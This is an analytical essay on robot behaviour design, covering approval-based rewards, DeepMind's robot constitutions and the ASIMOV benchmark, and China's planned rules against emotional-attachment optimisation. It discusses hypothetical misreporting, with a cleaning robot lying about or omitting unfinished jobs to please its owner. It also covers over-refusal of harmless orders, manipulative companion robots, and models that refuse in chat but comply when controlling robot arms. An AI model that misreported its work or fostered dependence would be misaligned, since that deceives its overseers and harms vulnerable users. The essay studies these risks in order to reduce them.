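### Keeping approval in its place

One repair is to score truth separately from tone. If a true report earns an extra w_V points and a false one earns none, the cleaning robot's honest report scores higher as long as w_V is greater than 0.3 · w_A. If a lie pleased the owner more, w_V would have to be larger. Somebody also has to check whether the report is true, and if that check relies on the owner's impression, the second score has the same fault as the first.

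Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but they leave open whether either would work. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers some encouragement. It found that ordinary warmth training weakened models' safety, which Ibrahim's test of harmful requests had not shown. Training with a less agreeable persona improved safety and still made the models sound warmer than the originals, though it slightly reduced their general knowledge.

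The same study offers a geometric explanation. Warmth and readiness to comply may correspond to directions in a model's internal activity. If the angle between them is θ, moving the activity a distance *d* towards warmth also moves it *d* · cos θ towards compliance. That is half of *d* at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees, where a designer could change the model's tone without making it more compliant. The overlap between the two directions was large in a Llama model but already small in a Mistral and a Qwen model, so this explanation may not fit every case.

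Separate scores can at least reveal when fixing one problem causes another. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for flattery and for how well they acknowledged people's feelings. Instructing the models to put accuracy first made all eight flatter people less, but also made them worse at acknowledging feelings. About half of the new failures to acknowledge feelings were severe.

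Another repair is to ask for the rating later, after the owner has had time to look around. Suppose the honest report still earns 0.6, and the lie earns 0.9 if the owner never notices and 0.1 if they do. With a probability *p* that the owner notices, the lie earns on average:

0.9 · (1 − *p*) + 0.1 · *p* = 0.9 − 0.8 · *p*.

This is below 0.6 only if *p* is above 0.375. Delayed ratings would therefore discourage the robot from lying about a dirty bathroom, but probably not about the dust behind the wardrobe. The delay also makes it harder to tell which action a rating refers to. TAMER had to divide the credit among actions within a span of less than half a second, while a rating the next morning could refer to anything the robot did the day before.

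The safest fix is to limit which behaviours the robot may adjust to win approval. Its maker could let people's reactions shape behaviour for which their feelings are a good guide, such as its volume, its phrasing and how much distance it keeps beyond a safe minimum. Reactions should not affect what it reports as fact, which medicine it brings or when it calls a nurse. A state can set such limits too, as China has done by banning optimisation for emotional attachment.

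Under a hard limit of this kind, the cleaning robot could still learn that its owner prefers "I did seven jobs, and the bathroom, the windows and the oven are left" to a bare list of failures. The limit also has to cover omissions, because "I did seven jobs" is true, and an owner who has forgotten that there were ten would probably like that report best.

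## Google DeepMind's robot constitutions: rules written in plain language

The cleaning robot's owner could state its limit in one sentence: "Report every job you were given, including the ones you did not finish." If a foundation model directs the robot, its maker can simply give the model that sentence. A robot constitution is a list of such rules in ordinary language.

Google DeepMind's engineers first wrote these rules by hand. AutoRT, a system from early 2024, used a foundation model to generate tasks for a fleet of robots. Its constitution ruled out tasks that involved people, animals or sharp objects. A hospital robot could not work under that rule, since nearly everything it does involves people. In 2025 Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, used models to generate the rules from examples of things going wrong.

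### The child and the trash

In one of the team's examples, a recycling robot receives an instruction to ignore a curious child and crush the trash. The model that directs the robot processes the constitution before the instruction, then checks whether following the instruction would break any of the rules. If so, it rejects the instruction or corrects it, for example by having the robot wait until the child has gone.

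Sermanet and colleagues call this "semantic safety", because it depends on what the things in a scene mean. Until recently, most research on robot safety was about avoiding collisions and reducing hazards close to the robot. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that a robot should not hand a child a hot cup of coffee. Avoiding collisions would not be enough here, because the robot could hand over the cup smoothly, without bumping into anyone, and the child would still get burned.

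A rule against endangering people need not mention children, coffee or crushers, because the model already has some information about all of them. One sentence can cover thousands of situations that nobody listed, whereas the mail robot at the lift needed a table row for each. But two models can apply the same sentence differently, and nobody can tell from the text how a robot will apply it.

This matters most when a rule covers a conflict between a task and someone's feelings. Suppose the hospital writes, "Do not alarm patients unless the delivery is urgent." The model has to determine whether passing at 60 centimetres would alarm the patient with the drip stand, and whether a blood sample counts as urgent. The robot is still weighing the patient's unease against the laboratory's time, but the balance depends on how the model interprets "alarm" and "urgent". An engineer using a weighted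 sum would at least have had to choose a number for that balance.

### How a model writes the rules

Sermanet's team started with pictures of real scenes. Models proposed changes that would make a scene undesirable, and an image generator produced the altered picture. Given a photograph of a kitchen worktop, a model might propose adding a toddler reaching for the knives. The team also used hospital injury reports. A report of a man who burned his hand on a pan could become a situation in which a robot is about to pass someone a hot pan.

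The result was the ASIMOV Benchmark, a collection of test situations for models that control robots. Sermanet and colleagues report that it contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. That is too many for people to write by hand, so the team used models for most of the work.

A model then drafts rules that would prevent the unwanted situations. Many of these rules overlap, so the next step merges them into shorter lists. The team compared constitutions of different lengths, because a general rule covers more cases but gives less guidance in each one.

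A longer constitution also risks making the robot refuse more harmless orders. If each rule on its own wrongly forbids only 1 per cent of harmless orders, at random and independently of the other rules, a robot with 20 rules would refuse about 18 per cent of harmless orders (1 − 0.99²⁰).

The last step, which the team calls auto-amending, is meant to make blunt rules more precise. The process looks for a counterexample, which is a situation where following the rule would be a mistake, and rewrites the rule to allow for it:

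new rule = amend(old rule, counterexample).

An invented example could go like this:

- The rule is "Do not pick up knives."
- A cook asks the robot to bring her a knife, so the rule becomes "Do not pick up knives unless an adult asks for one."
- An adult who is shouting at his brother asks for a knife, so the rule becomes "Do not pick up knives unless an adult asks for one and nobody present seems angry or afraid."

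The final version is better than the original but harder to apply, because the robot now has to judge people's ages and moods, and facial expressions are an unreliable sign of what people feel. Each exception also adds a condition that someone could fake to misuse the robot.

In the Andersons' program GenEth, an ethicist had to resolve each contradiction. Automatic amendment is much faster because it doesn't require a person. However, a model can only correct the mistakes it detects, and it may miss the same problems when it looks for counterexamples as it did when it drafted the rule.

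The injury reports went into the benchmark, but the robot constitutions that the team tested came from the images alone. This is a pity, because the reports record injuries that actually happened, whereas a model generated the hazards in the altered images.

### What the scores measure

To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues measured how often a model's verdict on an instruction matched a human label. The validation set, which the team kept for testing, has about 1,140 items with human labels. The team ran the test in a normal mode and in an "adversary" mode meant to imitate hostile prompting, and averaged the two for its main results.

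| Constitution | Mode | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best generated constitution | Average of both | 84.3% |
| One constitution before amendment | Average of both | 68.7% |
| The same constitution after amendment | Average of both | 80.6% |
| None | Normal only | 83.6% |
| Best generated constitution | Normal only | 87.7% |

The 84.3 per cent figure in the abstract was higher than the scores with no constitution or with human-written ones. In normal mode, though, the model agreed with the labels 83.6 per cent of the time without a constitution, and the best constitution added only 4.1 points. On 1,140 items, that would be about 47 more correct verdicts.

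That is still a useful gain, since it removes a quarter of the disagreements. But it means that most of the robot's good judgment came from the model's training rather than the rules people can read. A hospital that approved the constitution would be approving the smaller part of what determines the robot's behaviour.

Amending the rules made a bigger difference, raising one constitution's average score by almost 12 points. Its original rules may have been so blunt that they forbade sensible actions as well as dangerous ones. Even after amendment, it scored lower than the best constitution, so adding exceptions did not fully make up for the weaknesses of the original rules.

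The comparison is weaker evidence against human rule-writers than it seems. The same research programme produced the generated rules and the test situations, so the rules were probably based on cases similar to those in the test. A nurse or an engineer who had read a few thousand of the same examples might write a much better constitution than one who had read none.

### Whose labels

Agreement with the "human" labels also depends on who checked them. Gemini, Google's family of AI models, drafted the labels, and people then reviewed them. Sermanet and colleagues do not say whether these people were robot engineers, paid annotators or members of the public, or whether any of them had ever needed a drip stand.

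People checking a draft tend to accept an answer that looks reasonable, even if they would have answered differently from scratch. Suppose Gemini's draft is right on 80 items out of 100 and the checkers catch half of its 20 mistakes. The final labels then match the draft on 90 items. A model that gave the same answers as the draft would score 90 per cent, even though only 80 per cent of its answers are right. A tested model that is closely related to the one that wrote the draft could therefore score too high.

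There is also the problem of what the right answer is when people disagree. Suppose people are unanimous about 70 per cent of the items and split 60 to 40 on the rest. A robot that always sided with the majority would agree with a randomly chosen person this often:

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 88 per cent.

Two randomly chosen people would agree with each other even less often:

0.7 + 0.3 × (0.6² + 0.4²) = 85.6 per cent.

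An agreement rate is hard to interpret without a figure for how often the labellers agree among themselves. A score of 84.3 per cent would be excellent if people agreed with one another only slightly more often than that, but if they were nearly unanimous, it would mean that the robot was wrong about one time in six.

It also matters who is in the minority. If the people who find robots frightening are outvoted on every contested item, a robot could get the highest possible score without ever doing what they want on those items.

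### Unsafe, or merely unwelcome

People judged whether an instruction was desirable, which covers both safety and preference. It is undesirable for a robot to crush a child's hand or to put clean plates in the wrong cupboard, but nobody would treat these as equally serious.

An invented test of 100 items shows what a single score can hide. Half the items concern danger and half concern preferences.

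| | Correct on danger | Correct on preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution A | 48 of 50 | 36 of 50 | 84 |
| Constitution B | 40 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 84 |

Both constitutions score 84 per cent, but ten dangerous instructions are misjudged under B and only two under A. Most hospitals would want A, though someone choosing a robot to tidy a flat where nothing is very dangerous might reasonably prefer B.

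The score also does not show how often a robot would refuse to do its job. The best constitution had an error rate of 12.3 per cent in normal mode. Suppose a robot misjudged both harmless and harmful orders at that rate. If a hospital gave it 1,000 orders and only one was dangerous, it would probably refuse the dangerous one, but it would also refuse about 123 harmless ones. Everyday orders should be easier to judge than test items, so the real number would probably be lower. Still, nurses would soon stop using a robot that refused harmless orders several times a shift.

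Desirability could include people's feelings, since frightening a patient is undesirable. But the methods for finding undesirable situations tend to find physical harm. Hospital injury reports, for example, don't cover cases where a robot was only rude or annoying. In the recycling example, too, the conflict is between finishing the job and keeping a child safe. The child's curiosity matters only because it brings the child close to the machine.

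The patient in the corridor would make a better test of feelings. An item could pair a picture of the patient's back with the instruction "Overtake to save a minute" and the question of whether this is desirable. People would probably disagree, and some would want to know what the robot was carrying. Their disagreement would make the item hard to label, but it would also be the most useful thing a designer could learn from the item.

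### From a written rule to a moving arm

Later versions of the benchmark have concentrated on physical danger. Jindal and colleagues released the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, in 2025. It turns injury reports and limits on how robots may operate into realistic images and videos of safe situations becoming unsafe. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, one part tests whether models identify the risk and severity of an injury, another whether they detect danger developing on video, and another whether they follow instructions about a particular robot's body, such as limits on its force or reach.

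*ARC* reports that every major model tested on those instructions, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, had a violation rate of at least 30 per cent when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. These rules are far simpler than a ban on alarming people, since a model can compare a box's weight with a limit in kilograms. All three models are now more than a year old, so the figure is weak evidence about newer ones.

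Jindal's team responded by training models to write out their reasoning about safety limits in their instructions, so an engineer can see whether a model misread the limit or misjudged the box. This kind of training may matter more than better wording, since extra training greatly helped one of the models in Han and colleagues' household dilemmas follow its instructions.

Google DeepMind released its next generation of robot models on 30 July 2026. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the task and passes each step to another model that moves the robot. A new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe steps, can predict whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is a sensible addition to rejecting and correcting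 orders, because a robot that cannot tell whether a sample is urgent could ask the laboratory instead of guessing.

Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and restarts it only once the area is clear. This hard limit makes sense in a factory where people rarely enter the robot's area, but on a ward somebody is nearly always nearby. Stopping each time could delay the blood sample. It could also irritate the patient, judging by the low ratings for stopping in the small corridor study.

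These are the maker's own accounts. Outside researchers have tested current models more critically. *LEASH* (2026) tested how models directed robots through tasks with hidden risks, with 276 simulated runs and 13 runs on a real robot for each of the main models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra created a hazard in 11.2 per cent of the simulated runs, Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 9.1 per cent, and GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model listed, in 61.2 per cent. On the real robot, Astra and Argon each created a hazard in 2 of the 13 runs.

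Some of the failures were simple. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water. Argon kept moving a knife above a basket after a person had put a hand into the basket. In a simulated run, Argon also put several pills into a cup for a user who could take only one. The Andersons' medication robot would presumably have had a doctor's instructions to prevent this. *LEASH* interprets its results as suggesting that foundation models rarely plan for safety without an explicit policy, which supports giving them written rules.

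*LEASH* then added a safety layer with a separate reviewer. Astra's hazards fell to zero in both settings, and the share of simulated runs that it completed safely rose slightly, from 79.0 to 80.8 per cent, so the added safety did not hinder the task in these tests. Thirteen clean runs on a real robot are weak evidence, though, because a robot that created a hazard one time in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 13 runs without one.

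A model's answers in conversation may also be a poor guide to how it will control a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested seven recent models on orders such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster, and found that a model could refuse in chat but comply when controlling a robot's arms. A maker that checks a constitution only by asking the model questions could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

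Google DeepMind does not claim that written rules are enough. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. If three safeguards each independently missed 10 per cent of dangers, only one danger in a thousand would get past all three. But if they all relied on the same camera and it failed to detect a child, they could all fail at once.

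### Who can change the text

Sermanet and colleagues reject the idea of a single constitution for every robot, and they call written rules "an ideal medium" for governing robots that AI controls. A patient could understand a rule such as "Do not alarm patients unless the delivery is urgent", and a nurse could ask who decides what is "urgent".

People who can read a robot's constitution can't always change it. The maker trains the model and so largely decides how the model will interpret any constitution. Developers have the next most control, because the reasoning model is publicly available to them, and Hansen and Xu give examples of how to configure and prompt it. The model that moves the robot is available only to early-access partners, according to Parada. A hospital that buys a finished robot may find that the developer has written the constitution and locked it.

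According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, users can also redirect the robot without technical language. A nurse could tell it to take another corridor, for example. But a user could just as easily tell it to "ignore the curious child", so its rules must be able to override some instructions. The developer decides which users, if any, can change the rules themselves, and a patient in the corridor can influence the rules only through one of those users.

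There are good reasons not to let everyone edit the rules. A visitor in a hurry could delete the one about alarming patients, and a teenager could delete the one about knives. It is also easier to hold someone responsible for the result if one organisation controls the wording. The maker could reasonably set the rules that prevent serious injury and the hospital could write the rules on courtesy, with staff and patients able to propose changes. The hospital knows, for example, that people on its oncology ward have less patience with robots than people on its post-natal ward.

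*ARC* also notes that passing ASIMOV-Agentic does not certify a whole robot or settle what it may do at a particular site. This claim helps *ARC* argue for its own additional layers, but it is correct, because a laboratory test cannot determine whether a robot should enter a room where someone is dying.

In its model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) treats its earlier impact assessment and risk analysis for Gemini Robotics 1.5 as still relevant and reports gains on newer safety tests. The company's analysis of possible harms is useful, but it cannot replace consulting the people who will share a corridor with the robot.

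### Letting the public write the rules

People outside the company could also help write the constitution. Sermanet and colleagues mention that Huang and others (2024) tried this for a language model. About a thousand Americans proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals, and the researchers trained a model on the resulting constitution. The researchers chose whom to invite, combined similar proposals and reworded them for training, so the public had only partial control. Even so, the participants had some say in the rules, which people who will meet a delivery robot have not been given.

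A robot makes this harder in some ways. People choose to use a chatbot, and most of its mistakes affect only the person using it. A robot also affects the people around it, so a survey of its customers would leave out many of those with the most to lose. The public also tends to propose general principles, such as "Be considerate", which almost everyone can support because they leave the difficult decision to the model.

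Automatic amendment could help here if designers showed the counterexamples to people as well as to a model. Patients and laboratory staff could read the rule "Wait behind anyone who is walking slowly", then consider a robot carrying blood for an emergency operation. If both groups agreed that the robot should ask to pass, the rule would gain an exception that they had approved. If they disagreed, the hospital would know which case it had to decide. This would take longer than having a model do it, but people would need to review only a few dozen well-chosen cases for the hospital's corridors, and the model could handle the other 499,000 or so.

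It would then have to rerun the tests after every change, so that the patient with the drip stand isn't the first to discover that a new rule doesn't work. Adding "Ask before you pass" to the constitution takes a few seconds, but the robot may still squeeze past people without asking.

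## China's rules on emotional attachment to robots: the state decides

A hospital can change the written rules its own robot follows, but it has little say in how a manufacturer trains robots for everyone else. A state can set rules for every manufacturer. In late 2026, two Chinese ministries addressed the problem of people becoming too attached to robots, two days apart.

On 30 November, China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots, written by a subcommittee of the national committee on the ethics of science and technology. According to the People's Daily article *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力* (谷, 2026), the guidelines are a reference for research institutions and researchers. A developer does not break the law just by ignoring them, although a committee reviewing the ethics of a research project might hold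 the developer to them.

On 2 December the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. The standard would have much more force, because China's Standardization Law forbids companies to make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard. The ministry invited comments from 3 to 9 December on this and eight other planned standards, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety.

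### What the industry ministry has proposed

News reports disagree about whether a draft of the standard exists. The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) says the ministry released draft rules, but gives the date as 2 November, which is a month too early. Eastern Eye also mentions "draft standards". But 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, the report by the state news agency Xinhua, say the ministry wants comments on a project to write the standard. unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) says the ministry published a project plan and that the standard is neither final nor in force. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* adds that the drafters have 18 months. If they start soon and meet that deadline, they will finish around the middle of 2028. Until then, the provisions are only what the ministry intends.

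The reports also differ on how often a robot would have to disclose that it is a machine. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) says when it is switched on, Eastern Eye adds periodic reminders, and Hindustan Times says it would remind users "regularly". Xinhua's Chinese wording is 开机持续提示, which means that the robot indicates its identity continuously while it is on. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, says the same in English. Continuous disclosure is the right reading because the other accounts rely on Xinhua.

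The phrase doesn't specify how a robot would do this. A light or a label on its chest would be enough, and would be far easier to live with than a voice repeating "I am a robot".

### The provisions on feelings

Under the science ministry's guidelines, developers may not make longer use or stronger emotional attachment a goal of optimisation, according to the Xinhua report *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (温, 2026). For robots designed for emotional interaction or long-term companionship, developers should also assess the risks of attachment, dependence and difficulty in leaving, and give users a way to end the relationship.

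The industry ministry's planned standard would restrict "excessive emotional companionship" and forbid robots from inducing emotional dependence. Robots would need a one-touch switch to turn off their emotional mode, and they would have to get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. They would also have to make the continuous disclosure.

Disclosing that a robot is a robot probably does least for the people who are most attached, because someone who has bought a companion robot already knows what it is. It should do more for people with dementia, and for bystanders who meet a lifelike robot in a corridor and never speak to it. In *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (刘, 2026), a Science and Technology Daily article, the researcher Gao Xuesong argues that people can decide how to deal with a robot only if they know it is one.

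The switch needs a separate emotional mode to turn off. If a maker has trained the language model itself to be warm, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, there may be no such mode. The maker would have to load a second, neutral model or instruct the first one to be less friendly, which might not fully work. The people who depend most on a robot's affection are the least likely to press the switch. HeadTopics' *China Proposes Emotional Kill Switch for Humanoid Robots* says "users or operators" could use it. If so, a care home could turn off the warmth of a robot that a resident talks to every evening, and she might feel she had suddenly lost a friend.

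The requirement for consent to intimate contact is easier to defend. HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* reports that Nancy Dai of City University of Hong Kong, who studies how people interact with AI, singled out this provision because people have rarely had to consider touch when dealing with AI. But a robot that helps a patient wash has to touch her. If one confirmation can cover months of washing, a daughter might give it on the day the robot arrives without the patient ever being asked. If the robot has to ask every time, a patient with dementia may not understand the question, and someone else will have to decide whether the robot should wash her.

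### The ban in engineering terms

A maker might train a companion robot with a weighted sum:

U = w_T · T + w_H · H + w_L · L.

Here T is how well the robot helps its user, H is how many hours a day the user spends with it, and L measures attachment, such as how much the user expects to miss it. Under the ban, neither w_H nor w_L may be positive. They can be negative, because a maker may still penalise a robot for making people dependent on it.

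Removing the two terms is not enough, because other measurements rise with them, such as the share of owners who talk to the robot again the next day, the number who renew a subscription, and how often owners smile when the robot comes in. Ratings are also risky, because approval is already a misleading goal for a robot that reports on its own work, and people attached to a companion will probably rate it more highly whatever it does.

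Even a score for helpfulness can reward usage time again if the training program adds up the score over a week. In this invented example, one version of a robot helps and then says goodbye, while the other keeps finding reasons to talk.

| Version | Conversations a week | Help in each | Weekly total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says goodbye | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Keeps talking | 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |

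A program that maximises the total selects the version that keeps talking, even though its formula includes neither hours nor attachment. Using the average fixes this, but a robot could then raise its average by avoiding conversations it handles badly, which may be the ones with a user in distress.

A company can also select for attachment without putting it in any training formula. Suppose it lends each of two versions of a robot to 500 homes and sells whichever version more people pay to keep. If people keep the clingier one because they cannot bear to return it, the company has optimised for attachment through its choice of product, which a ban covering only the training code would not prevent.

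An inspector would therefore need to look at the company's decisions as well as its code. According to IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, a report from a Chinese technology site, the guidelines call for research that others can trace and audit. Developers should also repeat the risk assessment after a major update and keep records if they need a new ethics review. With such records, an inspector could check:

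- the formula and weights the maker used in training, and the instructions it gave to anyone who rated the robot;
- the figures managers looked at when they chose between versions;
- how long people used the robot before and after each update, and what they used it for;
- what the robot does when a tester says goodnight.

Hours of use are weak evidence on their own. People may spend an extra hour a day with an updated robot because it has learned to cook. The goodnight test is more convincing, because a robot that pleads with people to stay does what the ban is meant to prevent, whatever its formula contains. The inspector should also test robots that have spent months in someone's home, since a robot that keeps learning may become clingier after it leaves the factory.

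It is less clear who would carry out inspections. Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee that wrote the guidelines, told Science and Technology Daily that developers should bear the main responsibility and that ethics committees should review their work. Liu calls the ban on optimising for attachment a "red line", but under this arrangement developers mostly check their own compliance. The industry ministry could improve on this by adding the ban to its mandatory standard, with a test that an outside laboratory can run.

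### Rules for chatbots, and rules elsewhere

China has binding rules on emotional dependence for AI services that imitate people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025, and the rules took effect in July 2026. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Zhao places them among three new measures that mark a shift from broad principles to more detailed, risk-based rules.

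CNews' *Китай выпустил проект правил взаимодействия с антропоморфным ИИ* (2025) reports that the draft rules on anthropomorphic AI required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if necessary. Thanh Niên's *Trung Quốc đặt ranh giới đạo đức trong phát triển robot* says that the rules require platforms to detect psychological crises and limit how often people use the service. The robot guidelines ban makers from optimising for attachment, whereas these rules make providers monitor their users. Monitoring may catch someone in danger whom a well-designed robot would otherwise miss. But in a home, a machine with cameras would be tracking its owner's moods, which is hard to reconcile with the planned standard's demand for automatic privacy protection in private settings.

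Eastern Eye reports that the July rules prohibit virtual romances for minors, and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then removed intimate role-play from some of their chatbots. Hindustan Times describes a wider ban on offering minors any AI companions. Either way, the rules led companies to change their products within months, which voluntary guidelines might not have achieved.

Britain's national standards body, BSI, first published its BS 8611 guidance in 2016 and revised it in 2023. According to clauses of the first edition quoted by Fast Company, designers should identify ethical issues by "engaging with end users, specific stakeholders and the public", and should not exploit people's capacity to become addicted to a robot. They should also weigh the benefits of dependence against its risks. The example given is a robotic wheelchair, which may help someone with a permanent disability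 but harm someone who could recover by walking.

The wheelchair example shows that not all dependence is harmful. A widow who talks to a robot every evening may be better off if she would otherwise talk to nobody, but worse off if she has stopped answering her sister's calls. But BS 8611 is guidance, so a British robot maker can ignore it, just as a Chinese developer can ignore the science ministry's guidelines.

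The industry ministry claims that no foreign government or international organisation has set a similar standard, according to HeadTopics. That may be true of standards written for humanoid robots, but binding laws elsewhere already cover some of the same conduct. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability. A robot that frightened an old man into giving up his friends could fall under these bans. One that was merely hard to stop using probably would not, because the bans apply only where significant harm is at least likely. The Act also requires makers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but only by the first interaction.

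The United States has no comparable federal law. New York requires AI companions to tell users that they are not human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship, so it could apply to a talking robot as well as an app. China's planned standard goes further than either law on touch and the switch. The science ministry's ban on optimising for attachment is only guidance, but unlike the European bans, it applies even when significant harm is unlikely.

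### A week to comment, and makers among the drafters

BS 8611 tells designers to engage with the public. The Chinese ministry gave the public seven days to comment, though it had allowed far longer for a less sensitive document. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that this document, a draft guideline on the industry's system of standards, was open for comment from 25 August to 23 September. The internet regulator published its chatbot rules in December and took comments until 25 January.

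A week may be enough time to ask people whether a standard should exist, and few are likely to say no. It would be much too short for comments on the standard's text, where the meaning of "excessive" will matter to anyone who lives with a companion robot. The ministry can better claim to have consulted people if it publishes the full draft and allows at least as much time for comment as it did in August.

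The 18 months of drafting leave time to do this properly, but factories will keep making robots in the meantime. China made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, and an official expected over 100,000 for the whole year. Even with no further growth, factories would make about 150,000 more before the drafters had finished. Most of these will not be companions. Инк, a Russian business magazine, cites a forecast that 72 per cent of installations will be in logistics, manufacturing and the car industry by 2027. If that share applied to all 150,000, about 42,000 would go elsewhere, some of them to homes and hospitals.

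N1 lists the China Electronics Standardization Institute, Peking University and the manufacturers UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot among the main drafters. None of these five represents patients, old people or their families. Based on the figures in Инк, the three manufacturers together made 62 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025 (AgiBot 30.4 per cent, Unitree 26.4 and UBTECH 5.2).

It makes sense to include manufacturers, because they know whether a switch can really turn off a robot's warmth and what it would cost to keep the records an inspector needs. Without that knowledge, regulators could write a standard that nobody can meet, which would not protect anyone. But manufacturers also have products to sell. In June 2026 UBTECH unveiled companion robots with silicone skin that, according to Eastern Eye, can recognise and reproduce more than 20 emotional expressions and states, with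 premium versions at about $137,000. A company with such a product has an interest in a definition of "excessive" that starts just above what its own robots do.

Large manufacturers could also write requirements that their smaller competitors cannot afford. CNews reports that more than 150 Chinese companies were producing humanoid robots by late 2025, many of them similar. Three of these companies are named among the drafters, and the rest will have to follow the requirements. The ministry could, at little cost, add an old people's association and a few care workers to the group, who would know things about loneliness that robot makers do not.

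The ministry wants to limit emotional companionship from robots, but it is also promoting it. In 工业和信息化部、民政部's *关于开展智能养老服务机器人结对攻关与场景应用试点工作的通知*, it and the Ministry of Civil Affairs set up trials of elder-care robots from 2025 to 2027, and listed emotional companionship among the uses to develop. These aims can be compatible, since a ministry can promote cars and still set speed limits. The trials could also help the drafters, because each home-care robot in the programme must be tested for at least six months in at least 200 households. If the organisers recorded whether people saw less of their families or found it hard to give the robot back, the drafters would have evidence about dependence before they had to define it.

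The state may also want something other than its citizens' good. 聯合新聞網's *怕人類愛上機器人？*, relaying a CNN report, says that some researchers suspect policymakers are worried about falling marriage and birth rates. This is speculation, but a limit meant to raise the birth rate could apply even to a user who was perfectly happy, whereas one meant to protect lonely users would depend on whether the robot was harming them.

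### Why a state, and what it should leave alone

The best reason for a state to act is that competition discourages makers from changing their robots on their own. Suppose a robot that begs its owner to stay longer sells 10 per cent better than one that says goodnight. A maker that removes the begging loses sales to its rivals, so each has a reason to keep it, even if all its engineers find it distasteful. One maker's written principles, such as Google DeepMind's robot constitutions, cannot solve this because they do not bind its rivals. A mandatory standard removes the advantage because it applies to every maker that sells in the country.

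A state can also protect people who cannot bargain for themselves, such as a child who did not choose the robot that looks after her, or a resident with dementia who cannot compare terms of service. The guidelines call for special assessments to guard children, old people and people with disabilities against excessive dependence and emotional manipulation.

The vagueness of "excessive" is a serious objection, but the drafters can largely remove it by defining excess in terms of the robot's behaviour, such as pleading with someone who wants to leave, discouraging visits from friends, or claiming to suffer when left alone. Makers can test for these behaviours, and the robot does not have to diagnose its owner. A limit in hours would be easy to check but often wrong, because four hours a day might be too much for a teenager who has stopped seeing friends but reasonable for a bedridden man who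 has few visitors.

Many adults want a companion, and a rule that treats this wish as a problem overrides their opinion about their own lives. HeadTopics cites a 2024 Tencent poll in which 98 per cent of respondents were willing to try AI companionship, and a state media survey in which nearly half of young people had turned to virtual companions when lonely. Tencent sells such services, and people who are willing to try a companion may not want to live with it. But even if the figure were much lower, a strict limit would affect many people who had harmed no one.

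The ban on optimising for attachment avoids most of this conflict. It allows an adult to become as fond of a robot as he likes, and only stops the maker from designing the robot to deepen that fondness. A cap on companionship would also limit how much of it he may have. That is hard to justify for a competent adult, for the same reason that Emma's doctor should not usually decide whether she gets a drink. The drafters could keep a cap for children and require that robots for adults let them leave whenever they want.
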